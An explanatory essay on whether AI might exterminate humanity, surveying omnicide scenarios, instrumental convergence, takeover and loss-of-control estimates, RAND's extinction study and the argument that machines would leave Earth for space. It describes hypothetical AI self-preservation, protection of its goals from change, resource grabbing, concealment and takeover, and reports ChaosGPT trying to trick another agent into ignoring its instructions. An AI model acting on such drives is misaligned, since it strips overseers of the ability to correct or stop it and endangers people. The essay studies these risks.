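# Would AI exterminate humanity? Deliberate design, side effects, and the argument that Earth suits humans better than machines

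## What would it mean for an AI to exterminate humanity?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence would mean that AI systems, or people using them, caused the death of every human. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement on the importance of reducing that risk. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), the signatories included the three most cited AI researchers in history, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the paper because many people respond to such warnings by asking, "But how?"

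Some writers argue that nobody would build a machine to exterminate humanity, and that an advanced machine would have no reason of its own to do it. One version of this, which we can call the separate-habitats argument, is that humans and machines would have little to fight over because Earth suits humans and machines would do better in space. Critics reply that a machine could kill humans without having any quarrel with them. It might want something that humans depend on, or it might worry about what humans will build next.

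### Three routes to extinction

Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, sort extinction scenarios by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. The dispute over habitats calls for a slightly different division, based on the role human deaths play in the plan.

People might build or direct an AI for the purpose of killing everyone. An AI built for some other job might also kill humans as a means to that job, much as a burglar might shoot a witness. Or humans might die as a side effect, while the AI pursues a goal that their deaths do nothing to advance. This third case is side-effect extinction. It differs from killing as a means because the AI's plan would still work if the humans somehow survived. For example, a builder who drains a pond to lay foundations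 kills the fish, but the house would stand just as well if the fish had found another pond.

In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, humans die as a side effect of gradual economic change. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Humans protest, but by then they have little money and few votes. The machines kill the violent protesters as pests, and most of the other humans starve.

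Only one of Critch and Tsimerman's three human-intent scenarios describes deliberate extermination. In that scenario, small groups of individuals who want humanity gone rehearse the attack in simulated worlds. In the scenario about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and the retaliation escalates until almost everyone is dead. In the scenario about companies, a robotics firm at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. Critch and Tsimerman count these last two as intentional because somebody intends to kill, although nobody intends to kill everyone.

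Their remaining scenario, about the AI's own intent, combines two routes. AI systems first win a war for control, killing people as a means to that end. Later, when their economy no longer needs people, they harvest living things, including the surviving humans, for fuel and building material. By the test above, this second stage looks more like a side effect, since the systems want the material and the deaths themselves serve no purpose.

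### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

Writers on AI risk often conflate these outcomes, but the separate-habitats argument applies very differently to each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. This can happen without anyone dying or any AI system rebelling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

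An AI takeover is a more extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems (defined below) gain effectively all power, but even that would not necessarily cause extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%, given a takeover. In the other 75% of cases, it estimates that about 35% of people die. The expected share of people killed is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or roughly half. These are one author's guesses, in notes he calls "pretty low-effort", and the exact figures matter little. But they show that someone who takes both takeover and extinction seriously can still think humanity would probably survive a takeover.

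Most of humanity could also die while AI remains under human control, as in Critch and Tsimerman's company scenario, where the firm's robots obey their owners. So if the separate-habitats argument succeeds, it supports human survival under certain conditions. It does not show that humans would still run their own affairs, or that people would not use AI to kill other people.

### What it means for a machine to want something

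Both sides talk about machines that "want" things, but the word need not imply feelings. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition covers any goal and any kind of software.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the difference with airline passengers. They all bought tickets, but that doesn't mean they enjoy buying tickets. Suppose one passenger is flying to her sister's wedding. Being at the wedding is her final goal, or close to it, and getting the ticket is an instrumental goal. If the wedding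 moved to her own street, she would no longer want the ticket.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to, the standard model has it weigh each outcome's number by its probability:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

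Suppose the wedding guest assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time and 0 to missing the ceremony. A flight gets her there on time with probability 0.9 and a coach with probability 0.6, so the flight has an expected utility of 9 and the coach 6, and she flies. Her utility function doesn't include tickets, so a ticket matters to her only because it changes her chance of arriving on time. In this model, every instrumental goal works the same way.

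Omohundro argued that capable machines would tend to have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever being better off by their own standards. A machine able to inspect and change itself would have reason to remove such flaws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more reserved in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pointed out that an agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them, and may save itself effort.

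A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. Something similar happens when a call centre wants satisfied customers but pays staff for short calls, and the staff hang up on people. An indifferent AI gives no weight to the fate of humans, so its utility function would assign the same number to two futures that differ only in whether humans are alive. An AI can be both, but a misaligned AI might still care about people to some degree. An AI that terrorists built to kill everyone would not be misaligned if it tried to do so, because it would be doing what its developers intended.

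A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. A superintelligence would outperform people in engineering, strategy and persuasion, as well as in narrow tasks like long division, where a pocket calculator already does.

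### Intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any end. If he is right, a machine clever enough to exterminate people would not necessarily see that doing so is wrong, or even that a goal requiring it is stupid.

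He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considered the objection that moral truths might exist and might motivate anyone who fully understood them. He replied that an agent could still be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp those truths. This reply works largely because he defines intelligence so narrowly. Somebody who thinks that real understanding includes moral understanding can accept it and just decline to call the machine wise, but the machine could still harm people.

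The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible and doesn't predict which ones developers will produce. It is as consistent with a superintelligence devoted to serving humanity as with a murderous one. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) concluded that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so designers who want them must build them in.

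### Different goals, similar plans

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, because the same few things are useful for nearly everything. If so, some of an AI's behavior can be predicted even if its final goal could be almost anything. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in conference proceedings 2008) warned that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. It named a number of "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom's 2012 paper claimed more cautiously that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and observed that filing a tax return is a convergent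 goal for people in modern societies even though nobody has a drive to do it.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has become the standard illustration. In the 2003 paper, he imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing a goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This deliberately trivial goal contains no malice and no mention of humans, but each of the five instrumental goals Bostrom later named would serve it. Omohundro's list has a close counterpart for each of the five.

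| Bostrom's convergent goal | Nearest drive in Omohundro's list | Why a paperclip maximiser would pursue it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | Once switched off, it makes no more paperclips |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goal unchanged) | Protecting its utility function from modification | If someone changed its goal to staplers, there would be fewer paperclips |
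| Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement | A better planner finds better ways to make paperclips |
| Technological perfection | Using resources efficiently | Better factories get more paperclips out of each tonne of metal |
| Resource acquisition | Acquiring space, time, matter and free energy | More metal and energy make more paperclips |

Omohundro also listed drives for a system to model its own workings, state its goals as a utility function, act as a rational economic agent, and protect its measure of success from corruption.

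Both authors qualified their claims. Bostrom noted that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily obtain and use them, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. He thought that for software that can copy itself, the survival of any one copy might matter much less than the survival of the goal. Later researchers built formal models of when an agent takes resources, and critics have questioned whether most goals lead to the behaviour in the table.

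### One piece of reasoning, two conclusions

In Bostrom's story, the paperclip maximiser turns first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories, and humans die as a side effect. His 2012 paper added that such an agent would also have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal. He wrote in a footnote that human beings might be threats and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". A single machine could thus kill people either as a side effect of using resources or deliberately to remove a threat, and neither requires a designer who wants them dead.

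It could also leave people alone, or even help them, for as long as that produced more paperclips. Everything depends on a comparison:

expected paperclips if it acts against humans or their surroundings > expected paperclips if it leaves them alone

The machine acts when the left side is larger, but not when it is smaller. The same comparison applies to any final goal other than paperclips, provided the AI is indifferent to humans. Both the separate-habitats argument and its critics rely on this reasoning. The argument's proponents say that an agent acts where it expects to gain, and that humans own nothing a spacefaring machine could not get more easily elsewhere. Attacking humans would also take effort and invite resistance, so they conclude that the right side is larger.

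Critics of the argument that Earth suits humans better than machines give several reasons an AI might still exterminate humanity. *But why would the AI kill us?* responds to the suggestion that an AI might simply go and mine asteroids. It argues that comparing the energy on Earth with the energy in space is a mistake, because an indifferent AI can harvest both. The AI would have reason to harvest Earth's living things if they held more energy than it took to collect. Taking energy from space could also kill people, since Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to capture its light. The essay adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who wrote that you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping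 us alive?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the consumption of Earth for resources as the most likely result of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI.

The essay's conclusion applies only to an AI that is utterly indifferent to people, as its author insists when commenters press him. A separate argument has to show that real AI systems would be indifferent. An AI that cared even slightly about people would also weigh their survival, and if sparing humanity requires giving up little, that slight concern might be enough.

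So the two sides can agree on how such an agent would choose and still disagree about nearly everything that goes into the choice. Would anyone want an AI that exterminates humanity, and could they get one? Do the resources in space make Earth not worth taking, or only less urgent to take? Do the goals that real AI systems acquire lead them to gather resources without limit? How much industry, on Earth or around the Sun, would make the planet unlivable for humans even if they were never a target? What would an AI have to give up to prevent that, and would it care enough to do so? Would the value of humans as partners outweigh the risk that they might build a rival?

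## Would anyone design an AI to exterminate humanity?

People who think extermination would take a deliberate designer often begin with the origins of human aggression, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun do in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They describe intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but say this ability doesn't supply the goal. Animals got their basic goals from natural selection, which favoured whatever helped them survive and reproduce. Intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors rise to the top of their groups, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that machine intelligence can serve whatever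 goals people set, and that an AI would not want to take over the world.

Zador and LeCun draw some of their evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The males are presumably no smarter than the females, so something other than intelligence must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

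All this counts against one fear, that a machine will want to rule people simply because it has become intelligent enough. It also fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though Bostrom saw the separation of intelligence from goals as a reason to worry. The usual reply to Zador and LeCun is that an AI with no built-in drive to dominate could still seek power as a means to some harmless goal.

An AI might also acquire something like a survival instinct without evolving one. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario about the AI's own intent, developers train systems to imitate human behaviour, and the systems take on some of the human desire to survive and thrive. The trouble starts when a system that makes engaging social media posts realises that people might switch it off and seeks wider skills. The scenario is fiction, so it doesn't show how often real training has this effect. But the argument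 from evolution does have a gap here, because language models learn largely from the writing of humans, who did evolve.

Zador and LeCun are much less reassuring about deliberate misuse. They think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. They claim only that the robots would stay under human command, leaving humans with nobody else to blame. Nothing in their article rules out an AI exterminating humanity because someone told it to.

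### Who might want everyone dead?

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario about individuals, small groups want everyone dead for several reasons. Some want to punish humanity for past genocides, oppression or damage to the environment. Others think that human life is an endless cycle of unhappiness and want to end it. Some want AI to replace humans and make a "fresh start" without human flaws, and others regard killing everyone as the greatest possible display of power, although it would leave them nobody to dominate.

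Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how common such people are. They cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, as a real precedent for openly calling human extinction a good thing, but that movement hopes humanity will choose to die out, which is very different from planning to kill it. In their story, which is a guess about a future culture, the wish to kill spreads because simulated atrocities become popular entertainment, with online leaderboards for the most shocking acts. People can pass off talk of destroying humanity as a joke, and some of them mean it. Even if few people had this wish, individuals could plot to carry it out if AI could do work that used to take a large organisation.

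At least one person has told an AI to destroy humanity. In April 2023, a user gave that goal to Auto-GPT, an open-source program that uses a language model to break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out. According to The Quint's *There’s an AI bot named ChaosGPT*, ChaosGPT's objectives were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user ran it in "continuous" mode after being warned that it could run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

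According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It also recruited a second AI agent to help with research. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching Google. By the time Vice wrote about it, the bot's only effect on the world was two tweets, posted on an account with 19 followers.

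The user may well have been joking, since someone who seriously wanted everyone dead would have had little reason to post a video of the attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributes ChaosGPT's failure to its lack of both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, which is no reassurance about systems that have more of both. The newsletter also says this was one of the first things anyone did with Auto-GPT. A company or open-source project that releases an agent that accepts any goal should probably expect someone to give it the same goal within days.

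Developers try to block dangerous requests, but they often can't tell what the person asking wants, because a terrorist and a vaccine researcher might ask for the same help. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that it had blocked attempts to use its AI for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) gives the example of a research proposal to make a virus more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also help people develop better vaccines.

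### Writers who would welcome AI successors

Some writers look forward to AI overtaking humans as the leading form of intelligence. Mindplex's essay *Cosmists and Terrans in space* (2025) is by one of them, who expects conscious, superintelligent AI to eventually take over and spread into the universe, and thinks of these machines as our "mind children".

The two names in the title, Terrans and Cosmists, come from Hugo de Garis's book *The Artilect War* (2005), in which "artilects" are machines vastly more intelligent than people. As the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later put it, Terrans treat the good of humanity as the ultimate value, while Cosmists care more about intelligence, life and complexity flourishing throughout the universe than about the human species. Goertzel and the essay's author both call themselves Cosmists.

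Neither view requires anyone to die. In the scenario in the Mindplex article, most artilects leave for the stars and let biological humans keep the solar system. The machines maintain a kind of embassy there for people who later want to join them by uploading their minds. De Garis is much gloomier and, according to the article, predicts a war between Cosmists and Terrans that will kill billions. But even in that war, neither side would have to want human extinction, and the Terrans would presumably believe they were preventing it.

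Goertzel doubts that people could avoid the quarrel by merging with machines. The machine part could be enormously more intelligent than the human part, so he compares the merger to crossing a human brain with that of a cockroach or a bacterium. The author agrees that Terrans would hate such hybrids as much as they hated pure machines, but hopes that even a tiny human part might shape the character of the whole, as early childhood shapes an adult.

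The author also rejects de Garis's assumption that the survival of the human race is at stake, arguing that our mind children will ensure it "whatever happens". This argument holds only if machines count as members of the human race. If every human died and the machines flourished, someone with this view could say that humanity had survived, but it would be extinction in the sense that matters to most people now alive.

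A Cosmist has no particular motive to kill anyone, but may have less reason than a Terran to insist on safeguards, and would lose less by their own values if the safeguards failed. The people in Critch and Tsimerman's story who want a fresh start also hope for machine successors, but unlike the Mindplex author, they think living humans must be eliminated first.

### Weapons aimed at some people

People who build weapons want to be able to kill some people and protect others, including their customers. An AI that killed everyone would be useless to an army because it would also kill the people the army defends. Yet the Associated Press report on ABC News says that many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries, rather than in AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity.

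Critch and Tsimerman's story about states shows how a limited aim could get out of hand. Automation makes each country more self-sufficient, so countries trade less and come to see one another as expendable. To look tough in negotiations, leaders then program their drone fleets with stricter rules about when to strike back. Once the retaliation starts to escalate, any leader who tries to stop it looks weak at home, and the machines can keep fighting while the people they are supposed to defend die out.

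In this story, every government designs a defence system that does roughly what it was programmed to do, and nobody designs a system to exterminate humanity. To justify calling the result intentional, Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd by accident has murdered the crowd. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it can mislead anyone asking about motives.

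The paper's definition of omnicide also includes disasters that kill "all or almost all humans". Either outcome would be the worst event in history, but the difference matters a great deal for extinction, because if one person in ten thousand survived, hundreds of thousands of people would still be alive.

### Could an AI succeed if it tried?

The RAND Corporation, an American organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, published a study of this problem in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed it, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worried more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and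 too spread out. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to exterminate humanity. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads, and the researchers considered what would happen if an AI launched them all. There are too few to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The researchers also judged that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing nuclear weapons to be used, but that this could change if governments gave AI a role in decisions about their use.

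The team took pathogens more seriously. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The attacker's main problem would be reaching the communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length, the team could not determine whether extinction from a pathogen was likely, but could not rule it out.

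Ordinary climate change would not exterminate humanity even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. However, industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of these gases could make all of Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat" and said it could falsify their own hypothesis, though they acknowledged it was unclear what an AI would contribute to it. They added that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone, and that a small population of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

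So the team did not end up where it started. Vermeer's summary is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not completely impossible. In his account, an AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
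- the ability to keep going without people to support it

If any one of these were missing, the team concluded, the attempt would fail.

A designer who wanted everyone dead could try giving an AI that goal just by stating it, as ChaosGPT's user did. Whether the AI succeeded would depend on how capable it was and what access it could get. Keeping itself running without people looks especially difficult for now. The Sociable reports that the RAND researchers thought the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, and finding the last survivors would take further work after that. An AI might therefore keep people comfortable until robots could run the power stations, as the AI systems in Critch and Tsimerman's story do.

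RAND found that extinction would not be plausible in any of these scenarios unless some actor was intentionally seeking it. Of RAND's findings, this one most favours the idea of a deliberate designer, but the actor could be an AI that nobody meant to build that way. Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with everything on the list, "perhaps even unintentionally". The finding also covers only the three threats that the team chose, all studied as ways of attacking people. The team did not study machinery covering the world's farmland, so the study has little bearing on extinction as a side effect.

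### From a motive to the last survivor

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the RAND team had given no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three methods that humans had already thought of. More importantly, it argued that an AI would not have to kill everyone at the outset. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could then exterminate people by any means, over any length of time.

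This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single attack, because someone in control of a country can disarm it, divide it and find out where everybody lives. But the comparison with Rotterdam is weaker than it looks. The Dutch gave up partly because they expected most people to survive the occupation, and a population that knew its new rulers meant to kill everyone would have little to gain by surrendering. So an AI would have to keep its aim secret as well as win. Control would make extermination much easier, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to want it, and the Observatory itself says extinction would follow only "if desired".

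A commenter on the reply objected that it had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone, and asked for a concrete counterexample. Such requests are common and hard to satisfy. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit staff.

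In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki break the dispute into steps to make it more manageable. They give no probability of extinction. They argue that an AI-caused disaster would end in extinction only if something hazardous began, had serious effects in the real world and spread widely, people failed to stop it, it became a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and whatever might have kept some people alive also failed. Some of these steps may happen together, but each needs its own evidence. For example, an AI that is brilliant at mathematics might have no access to anything dangerous, and a disaster that killed billions could still leave survivors.

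Part of their analysis is a simple rule of probability. Applied to extinction alone, it comes to this:

probability of extinction through a catastrophe = probability of the catastrophe × probability that nobody survives it

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that somebody uses AI to cause a civilisation-wide catastrophe, and a 98% chance that at least some people would survive it. The probability of extinction by this route is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, the probability of extinction would still be only one in a hundred. The RAND study is mostly about whether anyone would survive, while warnings about terrorists, arms races and reckless companies are mostly about the chance of a catastrophe.

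The formula also helps show that a wish for extinction would lower the chance that anyone survives a catastrophe. Many people without that wish might start one, but someone trying to win a war would usually stop after winning it, and would have no reason to look for the last families on a remote island. Someone who wanted extinction would keep looking. A very small group with that aim might therefore matter more than its size suggests, though it would still need the means to carry on after the society around it had collapsed.

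Sienicki and Sienicki also list what could turn an AI into an independent danger: capability, autonomy, access to consequential systems, persistence over time, and strategic competence. They don't think a system needs all five to be dangerous, since a person with harmful aims could do the planning and use a system that has hardly any autonomy. The list overlaps a good deal with RAND's, but it doesn't include an objective of killing people, because they think that badly specified goals, training that generalises in unexpected ways and unsafe incentives inside institutions can all make a system dangerous without malice. They are just as demanding about those routes, and hold that anyone who argues that an AI with no wish to kill could cause extinction still has to explain why nobody would stop it in time and why no group of people anywhere would survive.

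## Why do some writers say humans are safe because Earth suits them and space suits machines?

An AI that nobody built to kill could still come into conflict with people if both needed the same things. Defenders of the separate-habitats argument try to show that they would not. They word it differently, but most versions come down to five steps:

1. Humans are adapted to Earth and can live elsewhere only with great difficulty.
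2. Machines don't need air, food or mild weather, so they can work almost anywhere.
3. Nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system lies away from Earth.
4. Advanced machines will therefore leave Earth.
5. Once they have left, they will have no cause for conflict with humans.

Few people dispute the first three steps, which are matters of biology and physics. The last two are predictions about what machines will do, and most of the disagreement is about them.

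### From grazing land to emigration

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the first three steps of this argument in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), where he called outer space "prime grazing land for machinery". People can stay healthy in space only inside massive equipment that imitates Earth, while small probes cross the solar system unprotected. He pointed out that the Apollo programme put people on the Moon for $40 billion, while Viking landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. He expected robots in the asteroids to mine material and build more robots from it. Their numbers would grow exponentially as long as they copied themselves faster than they wore out.

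Moravec did not think this made humans safe. He wrote that even well-meaning machines would endanger people because they could fill the same "ecological niche". They would cost less to make and run than people do, so they would have an advantage on Earth and a bigger one everywhere else. As a solution, he proposed that people transfer their minds into machines and join the expansion.

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) used much the same premises to reach the opposite conclusion. He described the human habitat as "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet" and argued that AIs will have the rest of the universe, so they "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compared them to the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley, and asked whether anyone wants to go back.

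That comparison undermines his argument. Humans spread around the world but never abandoned the Rift Valley, where they started, and well over 200 million people live in the countries along it today. The appeal of space gives machines a reason to expand, but step 5 holds only if they also leave Earth.

Tipler also has an argument that doesn't depend on habitats. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that violence declines as technological civilisation advances, and credits the decline to science, which depends on people exchanging ideas freely and peacefully. He thinks AIs will be "born" with the same attitude because they would need it to adapt to the extreme conditions of space. This is a fair reason to expect machines to cooperate with one another, but a much weaker one for expecting them to be careful with people, who would have little to teach them.

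Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, predicted in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that AIs will leave Earth because there is "a billion times more sunlight in space than here". According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he told a conference earlier that year that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere".

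In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber also argues that intelligent beings mostly care about their own kind, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. He says frogs are interested in other frogs, politicians in other politicians, and superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. People are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them, and he notes that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

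When the interviewer from The Hindu asked whether humans could go extinct like the Neanderthals, Schmidhuber said no, and pointed out how many frogs there are. But he conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some that nobody knew existed. This seriously weakens his argument, because he expects a lack of interest to protect us, and it didn't protect those species. He was also less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he expected AIs to have many different goals, "often at least partially conflicting with those of humans".

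Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian software entrepreneur, made a version of this argument in a 2015 blog post called "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias". According to a Vice article reproduced on cur.at, he thinks most conflicts between species come from competition over resources or from behaviour that is irrational for a species' long-term survival. He argues that neither cause would apply to a superintelligence, because it would need different resources and be more rational than humans. It could settle in deserts, ocean depths or deep space. Polar cold would help with cooling, a vacuum is good for making electronics, and a journey of a few hundred years is no problem "if you live forever".

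Svedic's version is weaker than Tipler's because some of these places are on Earth. A few machines in the Arctic and the Sahara would be out of our way, but a large number would not, because they would share our air, oceans and climate.

### Gause's flask and the treeline

The most developed version of this argument is in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude. Bardi starts with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in one flask with the same food supply, and one species died out. According to what biologists call the competitive exclusion principle, two species cannot coexist indefinitely if the same scarce resource limits both.

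At least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago, and only ours is left. Bardi thinks our ancestors needed so many of the same things as the others that they left them no room to survive, rather than exterminating them. He expects AIs and humans to compete similarly for land, because AIs will need it for solar panels and humans for farming. In the worst case, machines cover the whole planet in silicon and nothing biological survives.

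None of this requires an AI to want anything. Developers copy and build on the models that do well and discard the rest. Bardi already considers this a form of natural selection, although humans still do most of the selecting. If AI systems did more of the selecting, the kinds that spread fastest would become the most common, regardless of their other traits.

Bardi thinks humans can survive because competitors can live in different places. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but high on a mountain it is too cold for trees, so grass grows there unshaded. He expects a similar "treeline" between machines and people. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have ever lived. They work poorly in cloudy, wet or far northern regions, and he estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for humans. He concedes that machines could cover this land anyway, but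 thinks they wouldn't, because they would get a better return on their panels in space.

The analogy fails because machines can work on Earth even if space suits them better. A solar panel in Belgium, for example, produces less power than one in the Sahara, but it still produces some. Grass survives above the treeline because trees can't grow there. If trees could grow there only a little more slowly than in the valley, the grass would not survive, even if the valley had much better soil.

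A little mathematics shows what the treeline would have to do. Ecologists often describe competition with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Applied to humans competing with machines, the equation for the human side is:

yearly change in human population = r × H × (1 − (H + a × M) / K)

Here H is the number of humans, r is their growth rate when they have plenty of room, and K is the number Earth could support without machines. M is the number of machines, and a is the number of people each machine displaces by using resources people need. The human population settles at K − a × M, so humans survive only if a × M stays below K.

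In an invented example, Earth can support 10 billion people, and a million machines each displace 1,000 of them, which leaves 9 billion. If most of the machines' activity then moves into space, each machine might displace only 10 people, through the mines, launch sites and power stations it still needs on Earth. But if the number of machines also grows to a billion, they displace 10 billion people, and nobody is left. Moving into space protects humans only if each machine's demands on Earth fall faster than the number of machines rises. Bardi and Schmidhuber stress how much room machines would have to multiply, which makes that number larger.

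Even in his good outcome, Bardi expects machines to keep some of the sunny regions near the equator, where they would mine whatever is scarce in space. Humans would have the temperate and polar regions, which would be "mined out". Their population would be smaller and their technology less advanced, and they would have the ruins of our cities to recycle. He also hopes that AIs would be merciful, as the older civilisation is towards younger ones in Ursula Le Guin's science fiction, though he calls this highly speculative.

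### Would the machines stay away?

Moravec developed the idea further in later work, though he expected the separation to fail. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that Earth, "the garden of earthly delights", would be "reserved for the meek", partly because human voters would insist on it. They would tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth, which would push robot companies to do their research in space. Anyone who wanted to become more than human would have to give up their legal rights and leave.

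The companies would have laws built into their software, but those in space would have less and less to do with people. If the parent firm on Earth went bankrupt, its research division in space could redesign itself and drop the laws. Moravec thought Earth might need a "planetary defense" against what developed there. In the future he described, an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and he suggested that this might routinely happen to humans who stay on Earth too long before transforming themselves.

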